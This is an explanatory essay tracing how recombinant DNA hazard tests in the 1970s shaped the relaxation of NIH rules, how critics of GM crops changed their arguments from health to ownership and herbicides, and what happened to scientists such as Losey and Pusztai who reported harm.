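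Gorbach's sentence did not contradict them, because it was only about K-12 and only about epidemics. But it was easy to read as a general verdict, and people broadened it as they repeated it. In October 1977 one of the signers of the 1974 letter wrote to oppose a House bill, saying experts were almost unanimous that a bit of foreign DNA could not make K-12 "infectious or pathogenic", or even able to live in people. The Falmouth findings gave some support to that claim too, but a congressman reading his letter would not have learned that the specialists disagreed about transfer.

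The NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization jointly held the third meeting, on viruses, at Ascot in England in January 1978. The participants concluded that viral DNA inside a bacterium was probably less dangerous than the virus itself. Nathans had made a similar judgment but had admitted that no experiment had yet confirmed it.

### The polyoma experiments

The test planned at Bethesda was meant to supply that confirmation. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran it at the NIH, and their group published the results in Science in 1979, in papers led by Mark Israel and Hardy Chan. The group used polyoma, a mouse virus and the most infective tumour virus known for hamsters. Injecting a few molecules of its DNA directly into an animal can cause tumours, so the test should have detected even a small leak of working viral DNA from the bacteria.

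The group joined polyoma DNA to a plasmid, put the plasmid into weakened K-12, and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected, and the bacteria did not cause tumours in hamsters. Because polyoma was so infective, the researchers inferred that other tumour viruses were unlikely to do more harm.

Some tests without living bacteria did cause infections. Chan and his colleagues put polyoma DNA into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. When the phage DNA held two copies of the polyoma genes end to end, it could infect mice, because a complete polyoma genome could separate from it inside the animal. It was still much less infectious than polyoma itself.

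Grist gives a more alarming account, in which the weakened bacteria themselves gave some animals tumours and the NIH kept the disturbing results out of the major journals. This is hard to reconcile with the papers in Science or with the Office of Technology Assessment's summary, according to which the bacteria caused no tumours but some combinations of free DNA did cause infections. Grist's criticism of the publicity is better supported. At a press conference in 1979 the NIH announced that this kind of research was "perfectly safe", which no experiment on one virus and one bacterium could establish. The New York Times was about right in reporting that the risks were "considerably less than had been feared".

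Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in Nature in 1979 that people were reading the results too favourably. How reassuring the results are depends largely on the comparison. Polyoma DNA in a phage or a bacterium is far less infectious than polyoma virus, so researchers who already handled the virus had little reason to worry. But ordinary gut bacteria do not carry tumour viruses, so bacteria that carried even a weakly infectious one would give the virus a new way to spread. The usual reply was that there was no evidence that a virus could readily get out of the bacteria and infect an animal. The negative results with living bacteria support that reply, and they seem to matter more than the positive ones with loose DNA, because the accident people feared was the escape of a living bacterium.

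Others suspected that there might be "something special" about polyoma. At one meeting of the NIH's advisory committee, somebody proposed repeating the experiment with several more viruses. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the number needed depended on how a person saw the risk. For some people, one careful experiment with the most sensitive test was enough, while others would have doubted the result after any number of experiments.

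### Evidence from outside the programme

Some of the most influential evidence came from outside the NIH's safety tests. Sinsheimer had warned about breaching a natural barrier between bacteria and higher organisms. In 1977 Shing Chang and Stanley Cohen reported that E. coli could take up fragments of mouse DNA and join them to a plasmid inside the living cell, using one of the same enzymes that researchers used in the test tube. Cohen argued that laboratory recombinants were selected examples of something that happened naturally, which would mean that there was little barrier to breach.

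Cohen sent the findings to Fredrickson in September 1977, and opponents of the federal bills cited them before the paper came out that November, so critics had little chance to examine the experiment while it was influencing the debate. The experiment's weakness was that Chang and Cohen had treated the bacteria chemically to make them take up the DNA. They showed that the reaction could happen in a cell, but not how often it happened in a gut or a ditch. Cohen's broader idea has held up better than this proof, since DNA does move between species in nature.

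The drafts of Berg's unpublished update show how the new evidence entered the argument. One undated draft, probably the earlier, mentions "recent evidence" that certain supposedly novel molecules can arise in nature, and includes an admission that researchers needed more experiments on how well the altered organisms survive. The draft of February 1978 replaces "recent evidence" with "increasing indications", omits the admission, and calls the signers' earlier fears "exaggerated and unwarranted". Colleagues such as Marks and Watson had been saying much the same about those fears for some time.

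Basic research also greatly weakened the case against "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers put random pieces of an organism's DNA into bacteria without knowing what each piece did. Biologists discovered that plant and animal genes are structured differently from bacterial genes, so a bacterium is unlikely to make anything from them by accident.

Companies, however, wanted bacteria that would make human proteins on purpose. A critique printed in the US House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) proposed collecting more pig pancreases instead. This would be safer, it argued, than having E. coli "churning out insulin in our guts". In April 1980 a workshop in Pasadena, California, worked out how much insulin that might be. The participants assumed that:

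- insulin-making K-12 escaped, and somebody swallowed it;
- it replaced all the person's normal E. coli, which make up about 1 per cent of the bacteria in the gut;
- it devoted 30 per cent of its protein production to proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin;
- all the proinsulin reached the blood, although the gut absorbs proteins very poorly.

The result was 0.6 units of insulin, on top of the 25 to 30 units a person makes every day. This kind of calculation is a good way to answer a frightening scenario because every assumption errs on the side of danger, so nobody has to agree on how likely the accident is.

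The same method gave a less reassuring result for interferon, a protein that doctors were testing against cancer. Bacteria could release about 70 micrograms, the largest daily dose then in use, and nobody knew how that would affect a healthy person over the long term. The dose calculation also didn't address another fear on Peterson's list, that the immune system might react to an animal protein in the gut by attacking ordinary E. coli along with the engineered bacteria.

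### What the tests left out

Wright connected these episodes in *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?*, a 1986 article in Social Studies of Science. In her view, the meetings had gradually replaced a broad set of questions with a narrow one, whether a weakened strain of E. coli could start an epidemic. The answer to that question was reassuring, but the meetings had dropped other organisms, the health of people who worked with the bacteria, and deliberate misuse from the agenda, although nobody had shown that these were safe to ignore.

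She was right about the other organisms, at least at first. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that all the experiments had involved one genus of bacterium, and it suggested that Bacillus subtilis and yeast might need separate assessments. Later experience has largely filled this gap, since the millions of experiments without documented harm that Berg and Singer pointed to in 1995 were not confined to K-12.

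That record is weaker evidence about harm to workers. An epidemic would have been hard to miss, but a small rise in illness among laboratory staff could easily have escaped notice, because the guidelines let each institution decide whether to monitor its employees' health. Some companies monitored it voluntarily. At Eli Lilly, anyone ill for more than five days had to see a doctor before returning, and anyone taking antibiotics had to stay out of the recombinant DNA areas until five days after finishing them. Abbott Laboratories had a doctor look into any absence of more than a day. For most of industry, though, the evidence about harm from working with microbes was "almost entirely anecdotal".

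Even so, the controversy probably made laboratories safer. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) reports that Berg and the geneticist George Church both count better physical precautions among its most important results. Those precautions were worth having even if recombinant DNA was harmless.

Tests of K-12 could not address deliberate misuse, since a person who wants to do harm would not choose a crippled bacterium. The Asilomar organisers had excluded military uses from the start, so the debate had begun to narrow before the hazard meetings. Grace cites Baltimore's view that natural organisms remained more promising as weapons than artificial ones. If he was right, the omission did little damage in the following decades, but that was because of how the technology developed and not because scientists in the 1970s had tested for the risk.

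### How the rules came down

The pressure to relax the rules came before most of the tests, which also bears on Wright's argument. In April 1977, two months before Falmouth, a laboratory head who had worked under the guidelines for six months wrote to Fredrickson that imposing any restrictions on most low-risk work had been an error. The NIH issued the first major revision of the guidelines in December 1978, before the polyoma papers appeared in Science and before it published the details of a formal risk-assessment programme, though people at the NIH may well have known the polyoma results before publication.

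The NIH did have evidence for relaxing the rules. By the end of 1978 it had the conclusions of the Falmouth and Ascot meetings and several years of research without an accident. In some ways it moved slowly. Walters, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, blames the 1976 guidelines for not explaining how to revise them, so proposals to change them could look like attempts to break them. Members of Congress who seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency may have slowed the NIH further.

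After that the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. In September 1979 its advisory committee, which by then had more members from outside science, voted to exempt most experiments using E. coli K-12. A Harvard microbiologist asked Fredrickson to reconsider, mainly because he thought the process was moving too fast. When some scientists proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, chose to relax them further but keep the committee. By about 1982 local institutions were handling most of the remaining oversight. Other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, which suggests that the reasons were not specific to American politics, though scientists everywhere also wanted to keep up with their competitors.

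The Office of Technology Assessment reported general agreement that researchers should still not put genes for known toxins or venoms into bacteria. When the National Academies looked back, the feared hazards had not appeared and most experiments had moved to the lowest level of containment, but the Academies still considered the intentional release of new organisms into the environment an open question. Years of work on keeping bacteria in the laboratory did little to answer it, because altered crops are meant to grow outdoors.

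## How did critics of genetically modified crops change their case?

The scientists at Asilomar were warning about their own experiments, which they could stop. Most critics of GM crops were outsiders, such as environmental groups and farmers' networks. They had little say over the rules, so they needed public support, and an insulting word helped them get it.

Shapiro (1999) searched a newspaper database and concluded in *Frankenfood* that Paul Lewis had coined that word in his letter of June 1992. Members of Weight Watchers had been using "Frankenstein food" for food they were addicted to, according to *‘Frankenstein food’* (2022), an entry on the website Word Histories. Lewis was supporting an article by Sheldon Krimsky, the sociologist who had criticised the choice of guests at Asilomar. The article's headline, which Lewis cites in the copy of his letter on LINGUIST List, was "Tomatoes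 May Be Dangerous to Your Health". Lewis's joke therefore accompanied a health claim, but the word itself was not a testable claim. It could express worry about arrogant companies as well as about poison, so campaigners could keep using it as their arguments changed.

Some of the early health claims were specific. A new gene usually makes a new protein, and people can be allergic to proteins. In 1996 Julie Nordlee and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that blood serum from eight of nine people allergic to Brazil nuts reacted to a soya bean with an added Brazil nut gene. The seed company dropped the bean. Both sides could cite this case, critics because the danger was real and defenders because a routine test had caught it before anyone sold the beans.

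American regulators had approved StarLink maize only as animal feed, because they could not rule out that one of its proteins might cause allergies. In September 2000 Friends of the Earth and several allied groups announced that they had found it in taco shells. Some people said the maize had made them ill, but government scientists who tested their blood found no sign of an allergy to the protein. But the campaigners had shown that neither the company nor the regulators could keep an unapproved crop out of human food, which was a stronger argument than the one about allergies.

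### From health to ownership

Several arguments that later became prominent were older than the word "Frankenfood". In *Biotechnology's Bitter Harvest* (1990), Rebecca Goldburg, Jane Rissler and colleagues argued that herbicide-tolerant crops, which survive a spray that kills the weeds around them, would keep farmers dependent on chemicals. Campaigners were making this argument before their health claims began to lose credibility, though they gave it more weight over time.

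Rissler later worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. In 1993 she and Margaret Mellon published *Perils Amidst the Promise*, which was mostly about ecological risks such as genes spreading from crops to wild relatives. By 2009 the group was disputing the benefits instead, arguing in *Failure to Yield* that genetic engineering had done little to raise American harvests. In 2013 it conceded on its website that the risks were "sometimes exaggerated or misrepresented", without saying by whom. This is a rare case of critics admitting in print that the charge of alarmism was partly right. The group still listed new allergens as a possibility, but the main harm it described was the spread of weeds that herbicides no longer killed.

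Friends of the Earth changed its case in a similar way, but without any such concession. In the late 1990s it campaigned in Britain for a freeze on GM crops while scientists studied their safety. From 2006 its international federation published a series of reports, *Who Benefits from GM Crops?*, largely about the seed company Monsanto's market power. The 2008 report concentrated on rising pesticide use.

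Greenpeace added arguments but kept its position. In 1998 a House of Lords committee asked Peter Melchett, the director of Greenpeace UK, whether further research could change the group's mind about releasing GM organisms. He replied that the group's position was "a permanent and definite and complete opposition", because there would always be major uncertainties. His answer was honest but damaging to Greenpeace. Like Ethan Signer's objection to recombinant DNA, it made safety tests irrelevant, and anyone who wanted to call Greenpeace dogmatic could quote it.

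Critics won a concession by arguing about ownership that they had not won by arguing about health. In March 1998 an American seed company and the US Department of Agriculture obtained a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seed, so that farmers would have to buy new seed every year. Campaigners named it "Terminator". Monsanto, which was trying to buy the seed company, promised in October 1999 not to sell such seeds. The demand for labelling did not depend on proving harm either, because shoppers can want to know what they are eating for any reason. Californian voters narrowly rejected compulsory labels in 2012, Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, and Congress replaced it with a weaker national law in 2016.

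Critics seem to have changed their emphasis more because of events than because of the charge of fearmongering. The Terminator patent, the StarLink recall and the spread of resistant weeds each gave campaigners a new example at about the time they began to stress the argument it supported. The charge may have made labelling a more attractive demand, since nobody can refute a right to know, but that is a guess.

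Critics also continued to raise health concerns. In June 2026 the Philippine farmers' network MASIPAG objected to a GM rice enriched with iron and zinc, which the government had just approved for planting. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that the network warned of risks to health and biodiversity, and of corporate seeds that would trap small farmers in debt. MASIPAG also argued that poor nutrition comes from poverty and low wages, which "techno-fixes" would not cure. Feeding studies could answer the health objection but not the others.

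### Was the public simply ignorant?

Supporters of GM crops often said the public objected because it did not understand the science, and that campaigners had exploited this. Blair's complaint about "hysteria" was one version of this explanation. A recent version appears in *Kapihan Session Convenes Media and Biotech Experts for a Dialogue* (2026), in which ISAAA, a group that promotes biotech crops, describes a meeting it held for journalists with the Philippine agriculture department to bridge a "knowledge gap" and curb misinformation. Sociologists call this explanation the deficit model. It implies that objectors know less than supporters, and that their objections should fade as they learn more.

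George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, led a series of European surveys. In November 1999, interviewers questioned some 16,000 people across the EU's fifteen countries, about 1,000 in most of them. Only about a third knew that ordinary tomatoes contain genes. *Biotechnology and the European public* (Gaskell and colleagues, 2000) reported that the public had become more opposed to GM food but still supported medical and environmental uses of genetics. Ignorance of genetics ought to have made people nervous about all of these uses. Gaskell and colleagues concluded that people refused to accept a risk when they saw no real benefit or had a moral objection. The first GM crops mostly helped farmers to control weeds and insects, and shoppers gained very little from them.

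Surveys can count such opinions but are not very good at showing how people arrive at them. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports on 55 focus groups with ordinary citizens in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, held for the PABE project, which the European Commission funded. The participants knew little genetics, but their objections rarely rested on mistakes about it. They asked why anyone needed these crops, who would profit, who had made the decision and why nobody had told them earlier. They also doubted that farmers and companies would follow the rules in practice. Many cited the false reassurances about beef during the mad cow crisis as an example of how institutions normally behave.

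The press release for the PABE study, *Understanding policy myths about public perceptions of GMOs* (2002), called most policymakers' ideas about the public "mere myths". One was that people demanded zero risk. According to Marris and colleagues, the study's participants took uncertainty for granted and distrusted officials who denied it. If so, the charge of ignorance could make matters worse, because an official who believed it would respond to a question about who profits by explaining genetics. Some promoters of nanotechnology later took this seriously and talked of avoiding "another GM".

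The study's findings call for caution, because fifty-five focus groups cannot show what proportion of Europeans thought this way and because Brian Wynne, who helped to run the study, had already been criticising the deficit model for years. The model has since had some support. For *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues surveyed representative samples in the United States, France and Germany. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the worse they did on a test of scientific knowledge and the better they thought they understood the subject.

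These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Fernbach's result is mainly about the most extreme opponents, while most people in the focus groups were ambivalent. The charge of ignorance therefore fits some committed opponents fairly well, but it poorly describes the wider public that governments were trying to persuade.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice fits poorly with the argument about corporate profit, because charitable foundations paid for much of the work and poor farmers would owe no royalties. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer conceived it in the late 1980s, according to the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), a non-profit body in the Philippines that has developed the crop since 2001. The added genes make the grain produce beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds more than 250,000 children a year, many of whom live mostly on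 rice. In the Philippines, the crop was meant to supply 30 to 50 per cent of the average vitamin A requirement for young children and for pregnant or breastfeeding women, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice*. Capsules and a more varied diet would provide the rest.

Greenpeace first argued that golden rice provided too little vitamin A. In February 2001 it calculated that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked rice a day to get enough. This was a fair warning about hype, but Greenpeace assumed that people would get no vitamin A from other food, and in 2005 researchers published a version with up to 23 times as much beta carotene. Other opponents called the rice a Trojan horse, an appealing crop that would open countries to less appealing genetically modified ones. Grist's *Golden rice*, an article about protesters who destroyed a test plot in the Philippines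 in 2013, mentions this objection.

In June 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed an open letter asking Greenpeace to end its campaign against Golden Rice and GM crops in general. They wrote that "opposition based on emotion and dogma contradicted by data must be stopped" and asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a "crime against humanity". Greenpeace replied that nobody was blocking the rice. It said the rice had failed after more than twenty years of research, and that companies were overhyping it to win approval for more profitable crops.

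Greenpeace had a better case than the laureates acknowledged. In the same month, the World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016) noted that breeders still could not make the enriched strains yield as well as the varieties farmers already grew. Campaigners had not caused that problem. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone later found that most of the families at risk cannot grow the rice themselves, according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020). They would have to buy it from farmers who might have little reason to plant it. Supporters' claims about millions of preventable deaths leave out these difficulties.

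The reply became less convincing when campaigners later did block Golden Rice, whatever had delayed it before 2016. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for commercial growing, as The Star's *Philippines approves commercial use of genetically engineered rice* (2021) reported. In October 2022 MASIPAG, Greenpeace Southeast Asia and others asked the Supreme Court to stop the rice, along with an eggplant engineered to resist insects. The Supreme Court issued a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and on 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for both crops. The judges cited "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties", according to ABS-CBN's *Philippine court blocks GMO 'golden rice' production over safety fears*.

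The April ruling also barred new applications to use, test or import any GM organism until the government improved its risk assessments. The campaigners themselves asked the court to reconsider this part, because Philippine animal feed depends on imported GM maize and soya. On 15 August 2024, the court removed that clause but kept the halt on the two crops for lack of "full scientific certainty", as Inquirer's *CA* reported. Probably no food, including ordinary rice, could meet that standard. The national science academy protested, and the Philippine Rice Research Institute appealed. In December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the halt remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

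The laureates' accusation did not persuade Greenpeace to drop its campaign, and the lawsuit came six years after their letter. The accusation evidently did not stop the court from hearing the group's arguments either.

### Mark Lynas changes sides

One prominent campaigner, the British environmental writer Mark Lynas, did change his mind. In January 2013 he apologized at the Oxford Farming Conference for pulling up GM crops in the 1990s and for helping to start the movement against them. He said that writing books about climate change had taught him to respect scientific evidence, and that he had then noticed he was ignoring it on GM.

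Lynas also described what prompted him to start reading. In 2008 he wrote a newspaper article against GM crops, and a reader commented to ask whether he also opposed the wheel, since car companies marketed it. This is direct testimony that criticism changed the position of someone who had warned about a technology, but the reader was mocking his argument about corporations, not accusing him of spreading fear. Lynas was also telling a conversion story to a friendly audience, so his account may be tidier than the events were.

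The speech made him famous among supporters of the technology. He later worked with the Cornell Alliance for Science, a group that promotes biotechnology with money from the Gates Foundation, and Grist called his report on the trampled Golden Rice "angry but essential". But he lost the trust of many former allies, who regarded him as a turncoat, and some complained that he had exaggerated his part in the movement to make his departure more impressive. He was too confident when he announced in 2013 that "the GM debate is over". His book *Seeds of Science* (2018) was more generous to his old side, with a chapter on what the activists had got right.

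### Which claims survived

In May 2016, the US National Academies published *Genetically Engineered Crops*, the most thorough attempt to settle the factual questions. A committee of twenty, led by the entomologist Fred Gould, considered more than 900 publications, heard from 80 speakers, including critics, and read hundreds of public comments.

On health, the committee found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Disputed feeding studies by Arpad Pusztai and Gilles-Éric Séralini had kept claims of harm in the news, but many animal experiments on GM food were too small to prove much either way. The committee therefore also compared North America, where people had been eating GM food since the mid-1990s, with western Europe, where people mostly had not. Cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism and food allergies had not risen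 in a pattern that pointed to GM food. Such a comparison could miss a small or slow effect, but it is strong evidence against the idea that GM food was making large numbers of people ill.

The committee found no conclusive evidence that the crops had directly caused environmental problems, though it warned that long-term changes are hard to assess. John Losey's disputed study of monarch butterfly caterpillars had caused alarm about such problems. Genes had spread from crops to wild relatives, as Rissler and Mellon had predicted, but nobody had shown that this did any harm. Insect-resistant crops had generally reduced insecticide use, contrary to the common claim that GM crops always require more chemicals.

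The critics were more accurate about herbicides. Where farmers relied on one spray year after year, weeds evolved resistance, and the committee called this a major agricultural problem. Other complaints about herbicide-tolerant crops are harder to judge. Eco-Business' *Glyphosate-sprayed corn strips Mindanao hillsides of topsoil* describes a study by Indigenous T'boli farmers in the Philippines, who suspected that a switch to herbicide-tolerant maize had damaged their soil and silted up a nearby lake. One local study cannot show how common such damage is. The Union of Concerned Scientists was also largely right about harvests. The committee found no sign that GM crops had made average American yields rise faster.

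Toxicology cannot settle who ought to own seeds. Campaigners were right that patents restrict what farmers may do with a crop and that a few companies sell much of the world's seed. Their claim that farmers have GM crops forced on them is weaker. Philippine farmers were growing 741,000 hectares of GM maize by February 2025, up from about 11,000 two decades earlier. This suggests that many of them wanted it, though some may have had little other seed to choose from.

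### Europe's new rules

European law still treats GM crops cautiously, but it now makes an exception for some of them. The basic rules date from 2001, and in 2018 the EU's highest court held that they also covered plants made by newer methods such as gene editing. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a separate regulation for plants that breeders have changed by editing the plant's own DNA or by adding genes from plants it could cross with naturally. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules still cover these plants.

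The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out the regulation's two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and these are exempt from most of the GM rules. The rest go into category 2, which keeps the risk assessment, authorisation and labelling that GM crops already need. Category 1 plants need a label on the seed bag but not on the food. Organic farmers may not use either category, and companies must declare relevant patents when they apply for category 1 status.

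Critics were furious, but mostly for reasons other than toxicity. In a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) on the day of the vote, they accused Parliament of failing to protect "farmers, consumers and breeders", under a headline about those groups' rights. They lost on food labels, but the regulation keeps any plant engineered to tolerate herbicides out of category 1, however small the genetic change. Goldburg and Rissler were already complaining about herbicide tolerance in 1990.

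## What happened to scientists who reported harm from genetically modified crops?

Campaigners against GM crops could drop a weak argument and take up a stronger one. This is harder for a scientist who has published evidence of harm, because the result stays in print under her name and colleagues who dislike it may review her next paper or vote on her tenure. Other scientists were the fiercest critics of several researchers who reported harm from GM crops. Some of these researchers deserved much of the criticism, but what happened to them did not always depend on whether they deserved it.

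### The monarch butterfly

Bt maize carries a gene from the soil bacterium Bacillus thuringiensis. The gene makes a protein that punctures the gut of the European corn borer, a caterpillar that eats maize. The caterpillars of monarch butterflies eat only milkweed, which grows in and around maize fields, and the wind blows maize pollen onto its leaves.

In *Transgenic pollen harms monarch larvae* (1999), Losey, Rayor and Carter of Cornell University tested whether pollen from Bt maize could hurt monarch caterpillars. They misted milkweed leaves with water, tapped on Bt pollen until the leaves looked like ones from a maize field, and put five three-day-old caterpillars on each leaf. For comparison, they put caterpillars on leaves with ordinary pollen and on clean leaves. According to Prospect's *The butterfly flap* (2003), they did this five times, which makes about 25 caterpillars for each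 kind of leaf. After four days, 44 per cent of the caterpillars on leaves with Bt pollen had died, and none of the others had.

The experiment showed that the pollen could be poisonous, but not how often a wild caterpillar would eat enough of it to be harmed. The researchers had not counted the grains, and the caterpillars had nothing else to eat. John Losey, who led the work, repeatedly told reporters that it was preliminary. But he had also written of "profound implications for the conservation of monarch butterflies", and that made the front pages. Greenpeace demanded a ban, and its volunteers dressed as monarchs and collapsed in public. Friends of the Earth sent a fundraising letter asking what toxins that killed butterflies might be doing to "you and your family".

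Losey's best-known accuser was Anthony Shelton, a senior entomologist at Cornell, who had told him before publication that he did not have a "story". Shelton said in a university press release that eating a hundred pounds of salted popcorn at once would probably kill him, but that nobody would learn anything about popcorn from it. In testimony to Congress, he compared Losey to Rumour, the character who spreads false reports in Shakespeare's Henry IV. The popcorn remark was a fair point about dose, but the comparison with Rumour accused a junior colleague of alarmism. Losey was 37 and would come up for tenure in 2004.

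Some of the other attacks were wrong. The Scientist's *Bt or not Bt ... Transgenic Corn vs. Monarch Butterflies* reported that Nature's editor had to write to journalists to correct the BBC's suggestion that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. Monsanto said caterpillars would encounter very little pollen because little milkweed grew close enough to maize. Prospect calls this a bluff because nobody had done the research.

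Two Iowa State University scientists had told colleagues and the industry about similar deaths before Losey published. They had left potted milkweed in maize fields so that pollen would settle on it naturally, then fed the leaves to caterpillars in the laboratory. Hansen Jesse and Obrycki (2000), in *Field deposition of Bt transgenic corn pollen*, reported that 20 per cent died within two days, compared with none on ordinary pollen and 3 per cent on clean leaves. Their less publicised warning had not led to a large research programme. Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Prospect that her group had worked hard to publicise Losey's result because "without media attention we knew nothing would be done", and she may well have been right.

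### Toxicity times exposure

The biotechnology companies needed evidence quickly, so they paid for most of a first round of studies in the summer of 1999. They presented the results at an open meeting in Chicago that November, but their publicists called newspapers the day before to say that the pollen posed little risk. Several scientists at the meeting were less certain. Rebecca Goldburg, who co-wrote *Biotechnology's Bitter Harvest*, asked for research that did not depend on industry money.

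She got part of what she wanted. The US Department of Agriculture and the companies each put $100,000 into a fund, and a committee of five chose the projects. According to the Agricultural Research Service's *Q&A*, its members included a Monsanto scientist and Mellon. The researchers, including Losey, agreed to use the same methods so they could pool their data. In October 2001 they published six papers together in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS).

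The risk to a caterpillar depends on how toxic the pollen is and how much the caterpillar eats. Richard Hellmich and colleagues measured toxicity by feeding newly hatched caterpillars counted doses of pollen. With the common types of Bt maize, they saw no clear harm below about 1,000 grains per square centimetre of leaf. John Pleasants and colleagues measured exposure by counting the grains on milkweed. The Agricultural Research Service's *Butterflies and Bt corn* reports that they found an average of 171 grains inside the fields, 63 at the edge and 14 two metres away.

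The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates crops that make their own insecticide, put such figures together in a footnote to the EPA's *Bt Plant-incorporated protectants Biopesticides Registration Action Document*. It assumed that:

- 50 per cent of monarchs pass through the Corn Belt, the main maize-growing region;
- 18 per cent of their habitat there is maize;
- 25 per cent of that maize is Bt maize;
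- at most 50 per cent of the caterpillars that will become migrating adults are feeding while the maize sheds pollen;
- 0.1 per cent of those caterpillars meet enough pollen to affect them.

Multiplying these gives about one monarch in 100,000. In *Impact of Bt corn pollen on monarch butterfly populations* (2001), Sears, Hellmich and colleagues called the effect of the varieties then on sale "negligible".

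The result is very different for Bt176, an early variety also known as event 176. Its pollen contained up to ten times as much toxin as that of other types, and it harmed caterpillars at only 10 grains per square centimetre. The average milkweed leaf two metres outside a field had more pollen than that. If every exposed caterpillar met a harmful dose, the last figure in the EPA's calculation would rise from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Bt176 never covered more than 2 per cent of American maize land, but even at that share, about one monarch in 1,100 would have met a harmful dose. If farmers had planted it as widely as all the Bt maize in the EPA's calculation, the figure would have been about one in 90.

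The EPA approved Bt176 in 1995 without requiring tests on monarchs. Mendelsohn, Kough and colleagues (2003) explain in *Are Bt crops safe?* that EPA staff knew Bt proteins could kill butterflies but expected few butterflies to be exposed to them. The variety's registrations expired in 2001, during the EPA's review, and its makers did not renew them. Poor sales may have influenced that decision as much as concern about butterflies, but the critics were right that the EPA had missed something.

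But Losey had used Bt11 rather than Bt176, and Hellmich's caterpillars did not lose significant weight on clean Bt11 pollen, even at 4,000 grains. The caterpillars at Cornell most likely died because the pollen contained ground-up anthers, the parts of the flower that produce pollen, which hold much more of the toxin. When researchers sieved out the anther fragments, the harm disappeared. Shelton was right that Losey's result would not hold in the field, but a large dose of pollen was probably not the main reason. Monsanto was wrong about the milkweed, because many monarchs lay their eggs inside maize fields.

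Losey co-wrote one of the six papers but did not think they had settled the matter. He and John Obrycki worried that caterpillars in the field might eat whole anthers that had fallen on the leaves. Reuters' *Scientists fear new threat to butterflies from Bt corn* (2001) reported that four of the scientists had asked the EPA to renew Bt maize for only one year. Mark Sears, who led the risk assessment, replied that to a caterpillar an anther was "about as big as a city bus". The EPA renewed the main varieties until 2008 but required studies of longer exposure.

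Those studies partly supported the doubters. In *Effects on monarch butterfly larvae*, Dively, Rose and colleagues (2004) kept caterpillars on naturally dusted milkweed for as long as the maize shed pollen, at ordinary field densities of 122 to 188 grains. About 24 per cent fewer of them reached adulthood. Because most monarchs never encounter Bt pollen, the researchers put the extra deaths across the Corn Belt at only 0.6 per cent. That is small, but hundreds of times larger than the EPA's footnote implied. The EPA had counted only caterpillars on the most heavily dusted leaves, and long exposure did harm at much lower densities. Sears and Hellmich worked on the study, so they were correcting their own earlier work.

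The insecticides that farmers might use instead of planting Bt maize can also kill caterpillars. In one of the 2001 papers, a common insecticide killed 90 to 100 per cent of the caterpillars that ate milkweed from a sprayed sweetcorn field. The European Food Safety Authority remains a little more cautious about Bt maize. Its *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* calls the risk to butterflies "largely hypothetical" but still recommends 20 metres between Bt maize and protected habitats.

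The argument over pollen had drawn attention to one kind of GM crop, but another kind may have hurt monarchs more. In 2013 Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser, who had both worked on the 2001 papers, estimated that milkweed in the Midwest had declined by 58 per cent between 1999 and 2010. They blamed the weedkiller that farmers spray on herbicide-tolerant maize and soya. The National Academies' 2016 committee was not convinced that the loss of milkweed had caused the fall in monarch numbers, and researchers still disagree about it.

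Losey fared fairly well. Cornell gave him tenure, regulators read his work, and even Mellon and the companies praised the joint programme. The charge of alarmism did not stop research on the question. The companies helped pay for it because they wanted to refute him, and by joining the effort, Losey could keep disagreeing as a participant.

### Árpád Pusztai's potatoes

In August 1998, before he had published any data, Árpád Pusztai said on the television programme World in Action that genetically modified potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. He added that he would not eat such food himself. Pusztai was a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen and a leading expert on lectins, proteins that help protect many plants from insects. He had been feeding the rats potatoes with an added gene for a snowdrop lectin.

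The institute had agreed to the interview, but within days it suspended him, took his data and forbade him to speak in public. It later let his annual contract lapse. He was 67. Its managers had at first confused his potatoes with potatoes involving a different, poisonous lectin, which made the affair look even worse.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, then asked six anonymous reviewers to examine the data it could get. In May 1999 it reported that the work was flawed in design, execution and analysis, and that nobody should draw conclusions from it. Pusztai objected that the reviewers had used internal reports he had never meant to publish. The Lancet, a medical journal, called the review "a gesture of breathtaking impertinence" because the society had not waited for a finished paper.

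That October the Lancet published a paper by Stanley Ewen and Pusztai. For ten days they had fed groups of six rats the modified potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with the lectin mixed in. The third diet was a good idea because it could separate the effects of the lectin from those of the genetic engineering. The lectin seemed to explain a thickening of the stomach lining. But only the raw modified potatoes lengthened the small pits in part of the gut wall, and Ewen and Pusztai suspected that the engineering itself was the cause.
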